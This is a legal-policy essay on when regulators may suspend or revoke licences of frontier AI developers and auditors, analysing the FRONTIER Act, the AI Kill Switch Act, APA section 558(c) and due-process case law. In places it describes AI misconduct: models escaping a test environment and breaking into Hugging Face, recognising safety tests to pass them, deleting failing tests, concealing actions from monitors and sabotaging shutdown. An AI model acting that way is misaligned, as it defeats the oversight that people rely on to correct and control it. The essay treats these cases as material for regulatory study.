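The simplest ground for revocation is that the developer broke a rule. Developers can avoid this by being careful, so it gives them a reason to be. But a model can become dangerous without any breach, as officials believed Fable 5 had. A regulator that could act only on violations would have had to do nothing in that case or look for a violation to use as a pretext.

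A ground based on danger avoids that problem, but even the most careful developer can then lose its licence. The sanction should therefore depend on the ground. If the developer has done nothing wrong, the regulator should suspend its licence until it repairs the flaw, and should not fine it, because a fine would only punish it for bad luck. Revocation makes more sense for a developer that has lied to its regulator or repeatedly ignored orders, because better safeguards will not make it trustworthy. Congress allowed revocation of reactor licences on both kinds of ground, but a gap in a model's safeguards can usually be repaired, unlike an earthquake fault under a reactor.

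### Open phrases and closed lists

A statute could let officials revoke a licence whenever "the public interest" requires it. That phrase covers dangers nobody has foreseen, but it also covers almost any other reason, and a judge will rarely be able to find that an official misread it. A closed list of grounds excludes improper reasons, such as retaliation for a company's public statements, but will miss some dangers.

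Two recent proposals lean towards open wording. One is the planned SAFE AI Act, which would let officials stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This phrase requires the danger to be urgent but doesn't specify the kind of harm, so it could cover a financial panic as well as a pathogen.

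Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed making AI companies obtain federal charters and renew them every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) says federal safety inspectors could shut a system down by direct order, but mentions no grounds for doing so. Companies would also have a legal duty to prevent public harm. No large company could show that it had prevented all such harm, so a breach of that duty would be almost as open-ended a ground for revocation as the public interest.

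### "Imminent catastrophic risk" in the FRONTIER Act

Members of the House introduced two bills with more precise wording on 23 July 2026, and neither has become law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan published a revised summary in November, but no new text had followed by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

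The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or its use or release, will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
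- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. Thousands of small frauds do not count either, however much they cost in total, because no single incident reaches the threshold.

The definition sets how large a disaster must be but not how likely, so it is less exact than its figures make it look. A model with a 20% chance of causing $900 million in damage has an expected cost of $180 million, yet the Secretary could not stop it. A model with a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage has an expected cost of only $20 million, but the Secretary could stop it by treating 1% as material. Officials still need experts to estimate the chance, and the bill leaves officials to decide what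 chance is enough.

The word "imminent" also limits officials less than a reader would expect. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a risk can be present long before the harm is close. For example, a model that might help someone attack a power grid in two years presents that risk today. A judge might still insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but a drafter who wants to require that the harm itself be close should write that into the definition.

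The Secretary does not consider a model's benefits when making the finding, but outside auditors would judge whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. An auditor could therefore approve a very useful model that the Secretary could suspend on the same evidence.

The emergency power also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Officials may raise that figure but not lower it, even though the bill requires them to consider more efficient training methods. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing than that, Commerce would need a new statute to use the power on those models.

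### When an auditor must lose its licence

Developers would not need a licence under the FRONTIER Act. Large ones would have to file a disclosure statement each year before they could develop or release a frontier model, but nobody would have an express power to cancel it. The auditors that assess the very largest developers would need a licence, and the bill contains detailed grounds for revoking it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to revoke an auditor's licence on finding any of the following:

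- The auditor's plan for assessing developers is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The auditor has departed from its plan in a way that materially impairs its work.
- A change has compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models that it verified have failed to keep catastrophic risk acceptably low.
- Changes in technology have made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed in its other duties under the bill.

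An auditor can lose its licence over obsolete methods without having done anything wrong. For example, an auditor might test models by asking them dangerous questions, and new models might learn to recognise these tests and behave well during them. Even if the auditor followed its plan exactly, its approval would no longer show whether a model is safe. In other cases the auditor may be at fault, because every applicant must explain in its plan how its methods will keep up with the technology. Either way, the Under Secretary must revoke the licence, and the bill does not provide for suspending it until the auditor improves its methods.

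If a model fails after verification, the auditor can keep its licence by proving that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the model failed because the developer did not make the repair. This gives auditors a reason to look for weaknesses, but it may also lead them to report every weakness they can imagine, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

The bill also introduces the list with the word "including", so the Under Secretary could add further grounds by regulation. A drafter who wants a closed list would need to leave that word out.

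### The triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, took a different approach in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order action only after determining that a "covered incident" had already occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
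- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only one of these requires any harm. If a customer asks an AI agent to repair a program that fails its tests, and the agent deletes the tests instead, it has pursued a goal that nobody intended, so on a literal reading the Secretary could issue an order. The developer's protection is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Closing a service used by millions over some deleted tests would plainly fail that requirement. In harder cases, a court would have to decide how much action is too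 much, without any figures to guide it.

Lieu and Moran thus made it fairly easy for officials to act but limited what they could do. Obernolte and Trahan set a much more demanding condition for acting. Their bill does not mention proportionality, but it requires the Secretary to lift any part of an order that is not needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, which has a similar effect.

The AI Kill Switch Act does not make clear whether it covers new models. It applies to systems whose training would cost more than $100 million in computing, but only if the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, every new model is exempt at first. Fable 5, for example, had earned nothing in 2025. If it means all of a company's large models together, the leading companies'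 new models are covered from the first day. The department could settle the question when it updates the definitions, which it must do every year.

### Three cases under both bills

| What happens | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a way round a model's safeguards, with no known harm | Order possible if this creates a material risk of a listed catastrophe | Probably no order |
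| A model leaves its test environment | Report to Commerce; order possible only if there is a material risk of a listed catastrophe | Probably no order if the escape began in a test |
| A developer lies in a safety report | Fine, but no order unless the model itself is dangerous enough | No order |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the first case depends on what the bypass makes possible. If it lets any user obtain new help with a cyber weapon, the Secretary may act before anyone uses it. In June 2026, Anthropic argued in its defence that eight other models could do the same thing. Under the bill, the company could use this to argue that the help was already "publicly available". But it would not meet the bill's separate exclusion for public information, which applies only if the information is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Evidence that the flaws were already listed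 in a public database would be stronger.

The AI Kill Switch Act is a poor fit for the first case. Nobody has died, and a model that obeys a user who has tricked it is not clearly pursuing a goal of its own. An official could reply that the bill's examples of loss of control include acting against the developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context", but that argument is weak if the model has done so only in the researchers' structured testing.

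The second case resembles an incident OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. Two of its models, one of them unreleased, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anadolu Agency reported that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Both Anadolu and Broadband Breakfast doubted that the Kill Switch bill would have applied, since it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to other people. The printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the sponsors probably did not draft it with this case in mind.

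OpenAI would not have had a complete defence, though. The bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. The break-in at Hugging Face happened outside one, even if the test began inside. A drafter could remove the doubt by adding that the exclusion ends when the system affects anyone outside the test.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the escape would probably count as a loss of control, which a developer must report within 72 hours even if nobody has suffered harm. The emergency power covers internal use, so it could apply to the unreleased model too. But the Secretary would have to find a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That finding is plausible for a model that can discover unknown flaws and break into other companies' systems by itself.

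Neither bill treats a developer's dishonesty as a reason to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that knowingly makes a false statement in the report it must publish on a new model faces a fine of up to $1 million for each day the violation continues. The rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The fine for a violation lasting a year would be at most $365 million, which a developer with billions in revenue might accept to protect a profitable model. The AI Kill Switch Act's concealment trigger covers only concealment by the AI system itself, so it does not apply to a company that hides its test results.

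There is a good argument for this leniency. Shutting down a safe model over a false report would hurt innocent customers, whereas a fine falls on the company's owners. But officials rely on developers' reports to know whether a model is safe. A statute could address both concerns by requiring new outside tests after a serious false statement, and allowing revocation if the developer refuses them or lies again. Commerce could already order an extra outside assessment under the FRONTIER Act, though only of the largest developers.

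The government could also avoid a definition by giving a different reason. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes the emergency power as the only way to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter of 12 June relied on diversion to foreign military intelligence, so Commerce could argue that an identical letter fell outside the rule. But under the bill, the rule applies whenever catastrophic risk is a "substantial part" of the ground. Anthropic could then have pointed to officials' statements about cyber weapons, but it would have had to persuade a court that those statements revealed the real reason.

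### Public and classified criteria

Public criteria tell developers which precautions count and let outsiders check whether officials treat similar companies alike. Nobody outside the government could check the claim in June that only Anthropic's models had met the standard, because officials had not published the standard.

Officials have two serious objections to publishing everything. Developers could train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer, and attackers could make use of a detailed threshold. If a published criterion named the exact step at which most attempts to make a weapon fail, people attempting it would know where to concentrate. Thieves who learned only that a certain model had crossed the threshold would know that its weights were worth stealing.

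These objections apply more to some criteria than to others. A developer can easily avoid a computing threshold by stopping training just below it, but it can hardly control how many people an accident injures. Publishing the kinds and amounts of harm that justify an order therefore carries little risk. Test questions are most worth keeping secret, but a regulator could still describe in general terms the abilities it tests and the level it considers unacceptable, and give each developer its own results in confidence. The developer would still have to trust that officials had marked the secret test correctly, which is a good reason to let an independent expert with a security clearance repeat it.

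The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses this. Before the Secretary makes the full finding, officials must apply any methods the Secretary has published that bear on the danger, but the Secretary need not publish any. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions and reasons for them, so companies could gradually learn the standard from past cases. A duty to publish the general criteria before the first order would be better, because the first company to receive an order would have no past cases to learn from.

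### Fines, conditions and partial restrictions

A regulator could fine a developer, require it to repair a flaw or accept more testing to stay on the market, or restrict some users or uses. Lawyers call such a range of measures graduated sanctions.

Officials who hold back because they have no milder sanction may be acting sensibly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bypass might allow an attack costing $10 billion, and that shutting the model down would prevent the attack but cost customers $1 billion. An official who compares those sums will shut the model down only if the chance of an attack is above 10%. Suppose the official could instead block one function, which would cost customers $50 million and remove four-fifths of the risk. That would be worth doing at any chance above about 0.6%. Between 0.6% and 10%, an official who can only shut the whole model down will leave it running,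 and the public will bear a risk that blocking one function would mostly have removed.

The milder measure would also replace many shutdowns. With both powers, the official in the example should block the function and leave the rest running unless the chance of an attack is above about 48%. A full shutdown is still necessary for the gravest dangers. If the attack might cost $1 trillion, the official should shut down the whole system even if the chance is only about 0.5%.

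Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could limit an order to particular people, uses or means of access, or make it depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. But even the narrowest order would need a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Before that point, the largest developers would only have to respond to their auditor's recommendations. They would have 14 days to describe their plans, and the auditor would then have seven days to judge whether those were adequate. No provision clearly obliges a developer to fix the problem if the auditor finds its plan inadequate.

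Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes this kind of independent auditing, welcomed the bill but asked Congress to give officials more tools for closing such gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer to what Fathom asked for. When the Department of Homeland Security writes its rules, it must consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down, disable one capability, or move customers to an earlier version or a backup. But the department could order such steps in an emergency only after a covered incident.

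Milder measures can also be abused. An official who would not dare to revoke a licence may find it easy to add another condition, and a company will often accept a bad condition because fighting it would cost more. Each measure therefore needs its own ground. For example, a regulator might need only a written finding of a specific weakness to order a repair, but a material risk of serious harm to ban certain uses.

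Partial restrictions also have to be technically possible. In June, one became a full shutdown because Anthropic could not check nationality. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to be able to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, but the bill would not require them to find out who their users are. A licence could require identity checks for a model's most dangerous functions before release, so that officials could later cut off only the users who worry them.

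## Notice, a chance to comply and a hearing under US law

A list of grounds for revocation protects a developer only if officials must tell it which ground they are relying on and listen to its answer. No general rule of US law requires this or limits revocation to stated causes. Congress can make a licence revocable at will, as it did for power plants on public land in 1901. If Congress instead limits the grounds, the licence becomes a kind of property, and the Constitution requires notice and some kind of hearing, normally before the licence ends.

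The Administrative Procedure Act adds a rule for most federal licences. Before an agency starts proceedings to suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, unless Congress has exempted the agency or one of two exceptions applies.

### Section 558(c)

That rule is in section 558(c) of the Act, which covers the withdrawal, suspension, revocation and annulment of a licence. In the Government Publishing Office's official text, the notice must set out "the facts or conduct which may warrant the action", and the holder must have an opportunity to "demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements". A developer can therefore keep its licence by showing that it obeyed the rules all along or by correcting a violation.

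The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which licenses explosives dealers, follows this pattern in a short rule, *Opportunity for compliance*. Officials must give the holder their reasons and 15 days to reply with facts, arguments or proposals. If they want to skip that step because the violation was wilful or the public interest requires speed, they must allege this in the notice. An AI statute could usefully copy this last requirement, because a court can hold officials to a reason they had to write down.

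Section 558(c) does not itself guarantee a hearing. A licence holder gets a formal, trial-like hearing under the Act only if another statute requires the agency to decide on the record after a hearing.

Federal courts have often applied the exception for wilful violations to deliberate acts, even if the licence holder did not know that they broke a rule, and have also applied it to careless disregard of the rules. A developer that released a model on purpose after misreading a testing requirement could therefore lose its chance to correct the violation.

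The other exception applies when "public health, interest, or safety requires otherwise". Officials could invoke it in almost any dispute about a dangerous model, but the word "requires" should mean that giving notice would put the public at risk. Ten days' notice would endanger the public if a model is helping strangers break into hospitals, but not if a regulator has discovered false figures in a two-year-old safety report on a model that has since passed new tests. A drafter can make this explicit by allowing officials to skip notice only if the harm might happen during the notice period.

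The rule giving licensees a chance to comply also works badly when a model is dangerous but its developer has broken no requirement, because the developer has no violation to correct. An AI statute should therefore count removing the danger as compliance.

Anthropic could not have relied on section 558(c) in June 2026, even if it had held a licence, because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Administrative procedure*) exempts export controls from that section too.

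Section 4821 makes an exception for civil penalties. Commerce can revoke an export licence as a penalty for a violation, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing on the record. An exporter accused of a violation can therefore have a trial-type hearing, but Commerce can impose a new control by a letter that takes effect the same day, without accusing the company of anything. Congress had some reason for the difference, since a penalty depends on proving what someone did, whereas a new control depends on a judgment about future risk. But the company may lose just as much either way, and officials can avoid a hearing by not alleging a violation.

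Under section 559 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a later statute displaces these rules only if it does so expressly, so section 558(c) would apply under an AI licensing law that did not mention notice. The auditors that the FRONTIER Act would license could probably rely on section 558(c). A developer would have more trouble doing so, because the bill would let the Secretary stop its model without withdrawing any licence.

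### When a licence is property

Congress can exempt an agency from the Administrative Procedure Act but not from the Constitution. But due process protects only life, liberty and property, so a developer that wants a hearing under the Constitution would normally have to show that its licence is property.

The test comes from a dispute over a teaching job. In 1968 a state university in Oshkosh, Wisconsin, hired David Roth to teach political science for one academic year. It later told him that it would not renew the appointment, but gave no reason because its rules did not require one. Roth, who had criticised the university's administration, sued for a statement of reasons and a hearing.

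In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), Justice Potter Stewart wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that a person has property in a benefit only with "a legitimate claim of entitlement to it". Wanting or privately expecting the benefit is not enough. The claim must rest on something outside the Constitution, such as a statute, a contract or a mutual understanding. Roth's appointment gave him a right to the job only until 30 June 1969, and he lost.

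Stewart looked at the nature of the interest, not at how much it mattered to the person losing it. A modest welfare payment can therefore be property, while a licence worth $60 billion is not if officials may end it whenever they like. The main legal consequence of making a licence revocable at will is that the developer may have no constitutional right to a reason or a hearing, however much it has invested.

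A driving licence can be property. In November 1968 a five-year-old girl in Georgia rode her bicycle into the side of a clergyman's car, and her parents claimed $5,000. The clergyman, who drove between three rural communities for work, had no insurance, so state law required him to deposit that sum or lose his licence, whoever had caused the accident.

In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a clergyman in a dispute over the suspension of his driving licence after an accident. Justice Brennan wrote that once a state has issued a licence, the holder may need it to earn a living, so officials must use fair procedure to take it away. Georgia had held a hearing, but its officials had refused to consider whether the clergyman was at fault, even though the state would have restored his licence if a court had cleared him. The Court held that a hearing is inadequate if it leaves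 out an issue essential to the decision, as fault was in this case.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal limits on licensing AI models, thought it unclear how the Georgia case would apply to grounds unrelated to liability, such as a model's skill at writing software. Brennan's reasoning seems to imply that the developer must be able to dispute whatever fact the statute makes decisive. If a statute let officials revoke a licence because a model gives new help with cyber weapons, they would have to hear evidence on whether the help is new.

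Justice Brennan's opinion in *Bell v. Burson* (1971) came a year before *Board of Regents v. Roth* and did not discuss licences revocable at will. To decide whether a licence is property, courts have since looked mostly at how far the law limits officials' discretion. A benefit that officials may give or withhold at their discretion is normally not property. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a New York horse trainer had property in his licence because state law led trainers to expect to keep it unless they were at fault.

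Officials can also limit their own discretion by accident. In *Perry v. Sindermann*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a teacher without formal tenure might still prove that the college's rules and practices amounted to tenure. If a regulator told developers for years that it revoked licences only for serious breaches, and kept to that, developers might be able to argue that this practice limited its power to revoke. Congress could prevent this by providing that no practice or assurance limits that power, but developers would then have less reason to trust what the regulator told them.

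### Before the licence begins and after it expires

Mark and Scher want Congress to define when a developer's entitlement begins. They think courts are unlikely to find an entitlement before a model exists, but worry that money already spent on the model could create an expectation. This worry looks a little overstated after Roth, since spending money in the hope of a licence creates only a private expectation, not an entitlement. The Newport bridge company had also spent money in reliance on its permission. A clear rule would still reduce litigation. Congress might provide, for instance, that a licence to train a model gives no claim to a licence to release it.

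Another proposal is that licences should lapse unless renewed, so that the government never owes anyone a licence indefinitely. But under the last sentence of section 558(c), a holder that applies in time to renew a licence for a continuing activity keeps it until the agency decides, so a regulator could not end the licence by ignoring the application. If the regulator could refuse renewal without a reason, a one-year licence would protect its holder only for that year, after which the regulator could end it at will.

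### Limits on an unrestricted power

Even if a licence is not property, its holder may have a right to a hearing if officials damage the holder's reputation. Stewart noted that Roth's case would have been different if the university had accused him of dishonesty. The Supreme Court later narrowed this right in *Paul v. Davis* (1976) by requiring that the person also lose some legal right or status. Revoking a company's licence for lying to its regulator would probably meet that test. Awkwardly, an official who can revoke a licence at will can avoid the hearing by giving no reason.

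Officials also may not use even an unrestricted power to punish speech. Roth claimed to have lost the job for criticising the university, and the Supreme Court left that claim for trial. Justice Douglas pointed out in dissent that without a statement of reasons, a teacher can protect this right only by suing. A developer that criticised the government and then lost its licence without explanation would likewise have to sue, and would have to prove the motive from whatever officials had said in public.

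### Why Congress cannot offer security without a hearing

Under the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985), a statute that limits the grounds for revoking a licence, for instance to reassure investors, cannot also deny the holder a hearing.

James Loudermill was a school security guard in Cleveland, and under Ohio law the school board could dismiss him only for cause. The board discovered a 1968 conviction for grand larceny that he had not disclosed, and dismissed him by letter without asking for his explanation. He said he had thought the offence was a misdemeanour rather than a felony. The referee who heard his appeal recommended giving him his job back, but the civil service commission upheld the dismissal. The Supreme Court heard his case together with one involving another Ohio school board, whose lawyers argued that because the state had created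 the right to the job, it could decide what procedure came with it. Three justices had accepted this argument in 1974, reasoning that an employee had to "take the bitter with the sweet".

Justice Byron White rejected this argument, writing that a legislature may decline to create a property interest, but once it has created one, the Constitution sets the minimum procedure for taking it away. For a public employee, that minimum is modest. Before dismissal, the employer must explain the charge and its evidence and give the employee a chance to reply, in person or in writing. The employer needs only reasonable grounds at that stage if a full hearing follows.

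Congress can therefore either make an AI licence revocable at will and owe the developer no constitutional hearing, or limit the grounds for revocation and accept that the developer is due at least notice and a chance to reply. The second option burdens the regulator very little, unless the danger is so urgent that the hearing has to wait until after the order.

| Developer's position | Notice and chance to comply under section 558(c) | Hearing under the Constitution |
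|---|---|---|
| Licence revocable only for stated causes | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, normally before revocation |
| The same, but Congress has exempted the agency from section 558(c) | No | Yes, normally before revocation |
| Licence revocable at will | Yes, unless an exception applies | Probably not |
| Fixed-term licence that the agency declines to renew | Licence continues while a timely application is pending | Only if the law limits refusals |
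| No licence, and officials impose a new requirement | Probably not | Probably not |

Anthropic was in the last position in June. It could have argued that Lutnick's order destroyed the value of its contracts, which are property. But the order was formally a limit on exports, and the Supreme Court held in 1904, in a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries.

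If the company had held a licence revocable only for cause, the telephone calls of 12 June might have counted as its hearing, because White allowed oral notice and an oral reply. But the callers would have had to explain their evidence.

### How much procedure is due

Once a developer has shown that its licence is property, a court decides how much procedure it should get. The basic right is to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The case concerned a man who lost his disability benefits without an oral hearing. The justices held that he did not need one beforehand, because the decision rested mostly on doctors' written reports and he could recover the missing payments if he won later. They weighed three things:

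- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and the probable value of extra safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

A frontier developer has a very large private interest in keeping its licence. A benefit claimant who wrongly loses payments can be repaid later, but no back payment would restore the months in which rivals overtook a developer's model. Officials can reply that the Court has insisted most strongly on prior hearings for people who might lose the means to live. They can add that a company with billions of dollars and other products can survive a mistake, and that its investors knew the business needed a licence.

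The risk of mistake depends on what the two sides disagree about. In June the most important question was a factual one, whether the jailbreak gave users anything they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had the model and the staff to test this, and its later results would have been directly relevant. If the company and the regulator agree on what a model can do and disagree only about how much risk the public should accept, a hearing will correct fewer errors. It may still change the outcome. White observed that even when the facts are clear, dismissal may not be the right response, and that the best time to persuade the decision-maker is before the dismissal takes effect.

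Developers would gain little from demanding a courtroom-style hearing, because cross-examining an engineer is unlikely to establish what a model can do. A better safeguard would be to give the company the regulator's prompts and results and let experts from both sides rerun the test on the same version of the model. That might take a few days.

The government's interest is strongest when delay is dangerous. Smith, who proposed licensing each stage of AI development, thought that speed might be the most important attribute of an AI regulator. But the cost of hearings should count for less than it did in the disability case, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, while the rule in that case would have applied to a huge number of claimants. White also noted that a public employer shares the employee's interest in avoiding wrong decisions, and a government that relies on a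 model for its own cyber defence is in much the same position.

Some judges have treated this balance as an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials have a 30% chance of being wrong about a model and that a wrongful revocation would cost $5 billion. A written exchange that cut the chance of error to 15% would be worth $750 million. If the officials are right, each day the model stays on sale carries a 0.1% chance of an attack costing $100 billion. Since there is a 70% chance that they are right, each day of delay has an expected cost of $70 million.

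In this example, a three-day exchange would cost $210 million and be well worth holding, but one longer than about eleven days would cost more than it saved. Although real courts do not have such figures, the example shows why a developer might do better to accept a short deadline than to insist on a long hearing.

### From a written reply to a trial

The U.S. Supreme Court's most demanding requirement for a hearing before an official acts comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which concerned people about to lose welfare payments. They could appear in person, bring a lawyer and question hostile witnesses before an impartial official, who had to base the decision on the evidence presented. As of 1985, *Goldberg* was the only case in which the Court had required a full evidentiary hearing in advance. Most agencies offer much less than this, and a recent case shows how little may be enough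 when officials invoke national security.

China Telecom (Americas), a subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company, carried telephone and internet traffic in the United States with the permission of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). It held its international permission on the condition that it kept promises set out in a 2007 letter to the government. In April 2020 several government departments recommended revocation. The FCC ordered the company to show why the FCC should not begin proceedings, and the company responded with a 72-page brief and 15 exhibits. The FCC then began proceedings, took public comments and accepted another 62 pages from the company. In November 2021 it revoked the permissions and gave the company until January to stop the services.

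China Telecom Americas (2022) argued in its court brief that it should also have had a neutral adjudicator and discovery (access to the other side's evidence). It also claimed a right under section 558(c) to correct its faults.

The company lost on every point in the D.C. Circuit's *China Telecom (Americas) Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). Judge Harry Edwards wrote that the Communications Act prescribed no procedure for revoking this kind of permission, so the commission could decide on written submissions. The company did not dispute that the Chinese government ultimately owned it, or that it had the technical ability to monitor and disrupt American communications. It objected to the conclusions the commission drew from those facts, and live witnesses would not have helped to settle that dispute. Edwards upheld the decision on the unclassified evidence alone.

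The government argued that national security would have allowed the commission to skip the notice and chance to comply required by section 558(c). Edwards remarked that the company had not effectively refuted this, but he did not need to decide it. The commission had repeatedly asked whether anything short of revocation would meet its concerns, and the company had offered nothing that would. The company also appeared to concede that it could not comply, because the commission was responding to a change in American policy towards China.

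The D.C. Circuit (2023) followed this ruling in a case brought by Pacific Networks, another Chinese-owned carrier. The Ninth Circuit, a different federal appeals court, also upheld a revocation in *China Unicom (Americas) Operations Limited v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024), over one judge's dissent. Officials revoking an AI licence would cite all three rulings.

These rulings support written hearings, but they are a poor precedent for having no hearing. The FCC spent about a year and a half on China Telecom's case, even though it said the company posed an unacceptable risk to national security. An American developer disputing a test result would also have a stronger case than a company that could not change its owner, because a better procedure might correct the finding and the developer could fix the problem.

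The ruling on the 2007 letter should worry developers more. In it, China Telecom had promised to take "all practicable measures" to prevent unauthorised access to American records. Edwards deferred to officials' view that the company broke this promise by letting its foreign affiliates see the records. Its failure to tell security agencies about two applications to the FCC also counted as a breach. He held that these breaches justified revocation even without the finding on national security.

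Anthropic's promise in June to detect and address security risks proactively is at least as open to interpretation. A developer negotiating such terms should ask for specific duties and dates, and for a statement of which breaches can lead to loss of the licence.

Edwards also applied the three factors without deciding whether the permission was property. The FCC could revoke it whenever the public interest justified doing so, which is close to revoking it at will. His opinion therefore leaves room to argue that the holder of a licence that can be revoked on open-ended public-interest grounds is owed some procedure.

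### How strong the right to a hearing should be

In his 1964 article *The New Property*, the law professor Charles Reich argued that Americans increasingly depended on wealth that the government handed out, including benefits, public jobs, contracts, subsidies and licences. He warned that officials who could withdraw these things at will could also control how people behaved and what they said. He proposed protecting the holders like property owners, so that officials could revoke a licence only for relevant reasons and by fair procedure, and might sometimes have to pay compensation.

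In the 1970 welfare case, Brennan cited Reich and treated benefits as more like property than a gift. vLex's *Entitlement*, a legal reference entry, describes how Roth's case then made entitlement a central idea in the law. But in that case Stewart protected only benefits that some other law had already secured. A legislature can still keep people dependent on officials' goodwill, as Reich had complained, by writing discretion into the statute.

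Reich's argument applies quite well to frontier developers. Anthropic was suing the government when Commerce restricted its models, and a company in that position may hesitate to sue again if officials control its licence. But Reich was mainly concerned with individuals, and a company of Anthropic's size has lobbyists, lawyers and press attention. Its product could also hurt people who have no say in the matter. The better reason to give such a company a hearing is that officials sometimes get the facts wrong.

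By 1975 courts had extended hearings to many new kinds of decision, and *"Some Kind of Hearing"*, an article by the federal appeals judge Henry Friendly, questioned whether each needed full trial procedures. It listed eleven elements of a fair hearing in rough order of importance. An unbiased decision-maker came first, followed by notice of the proposed action and its grounds, and then a chance to argue against it. Lawyers, a written record and a public audience came much lower. Friendly also warned that the cost of procedure in a welfare programme may reduce the money left for people who deserve help.

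Friendly's article is more useful to an official refusing an application than to one revoking a licence. Friendly recognised that losing something is worse than failing to get it, since a licence holder has already spent money and hired people. Applied to AI, his list supports a short written procedure before someone who did not bring the accusation. Lutnick's letter of 12 June fell well short of this, because no neutral official had heard the company when he signed it.

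Mark and Scher make the modern case for speed in writing licensing rules. They urge Congress to exempt AI licensing from notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and answers the public's comments, and from review by the White House office that checks major regulations. By their account, that office can take up to 90 days on the draft and another 90 on the final version, with 30 to 60 days for comments in between. The total can reach eight months, not counting drafting.

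However, they are writing about general rules, not action against a single company. They accept that a court may require a hearing before revocation unless the model poses an imminent danger. Mark (2025) summarises the same work in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* and describes the analysis as a starting point for future work, because the subject lay outside the supervising team's expertise.

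Congress may not need to go as far as Mark and Scher propose. Agencies can already skip public comment for good cause, and Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government audit which found that agencies had issued about a third of rules without it. An AI regulator could put an urgent testing standard into force at once, then take comments and correct any mistakes they showed.

A full exemption would also make the individual hearing more important. Developers normally get to criticise a standard before it binds them. If Congress removes that stage, a company facing revocation may be the first to point out that a test measures the wrong thing. The officials hearing its case would then need the power to reconsider the test as well as decide whether the model failed it.

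## Suspending first and hearing the developer afterwards

A hearing before suspension could come too late if a model is already helping someone hack a hospital. US courts therefore let officials act first when waiting would be dangerous, provided they have adequate evidence and hear the other side soon afterwards. It is hard to decide how soon that hearing must be. Nuclear and aviation regulators have worked under short deadlines for decades, and the FRONTIER Act would make AI developers wait longer for a first ruling than licence holders in either of those industries.

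### What the Supreme Court allows

In October 1906 health inspectors in Chicago decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold-storage company's warehouse had gone bad, and told the company to hand them over for destruction. It refused, so the city turned away its deliveries. The company sued, arguing that food in cold storage would keep long enough for the city to hold a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), Justice Rufus Peckham wrote that the legislature could decide whether to require a hearing first, and could reasonably choose to have unfit food destroyed at once. The owner could sue for damages afterwards, and the inspectors would then have to prove to a jury that the food had been bad.

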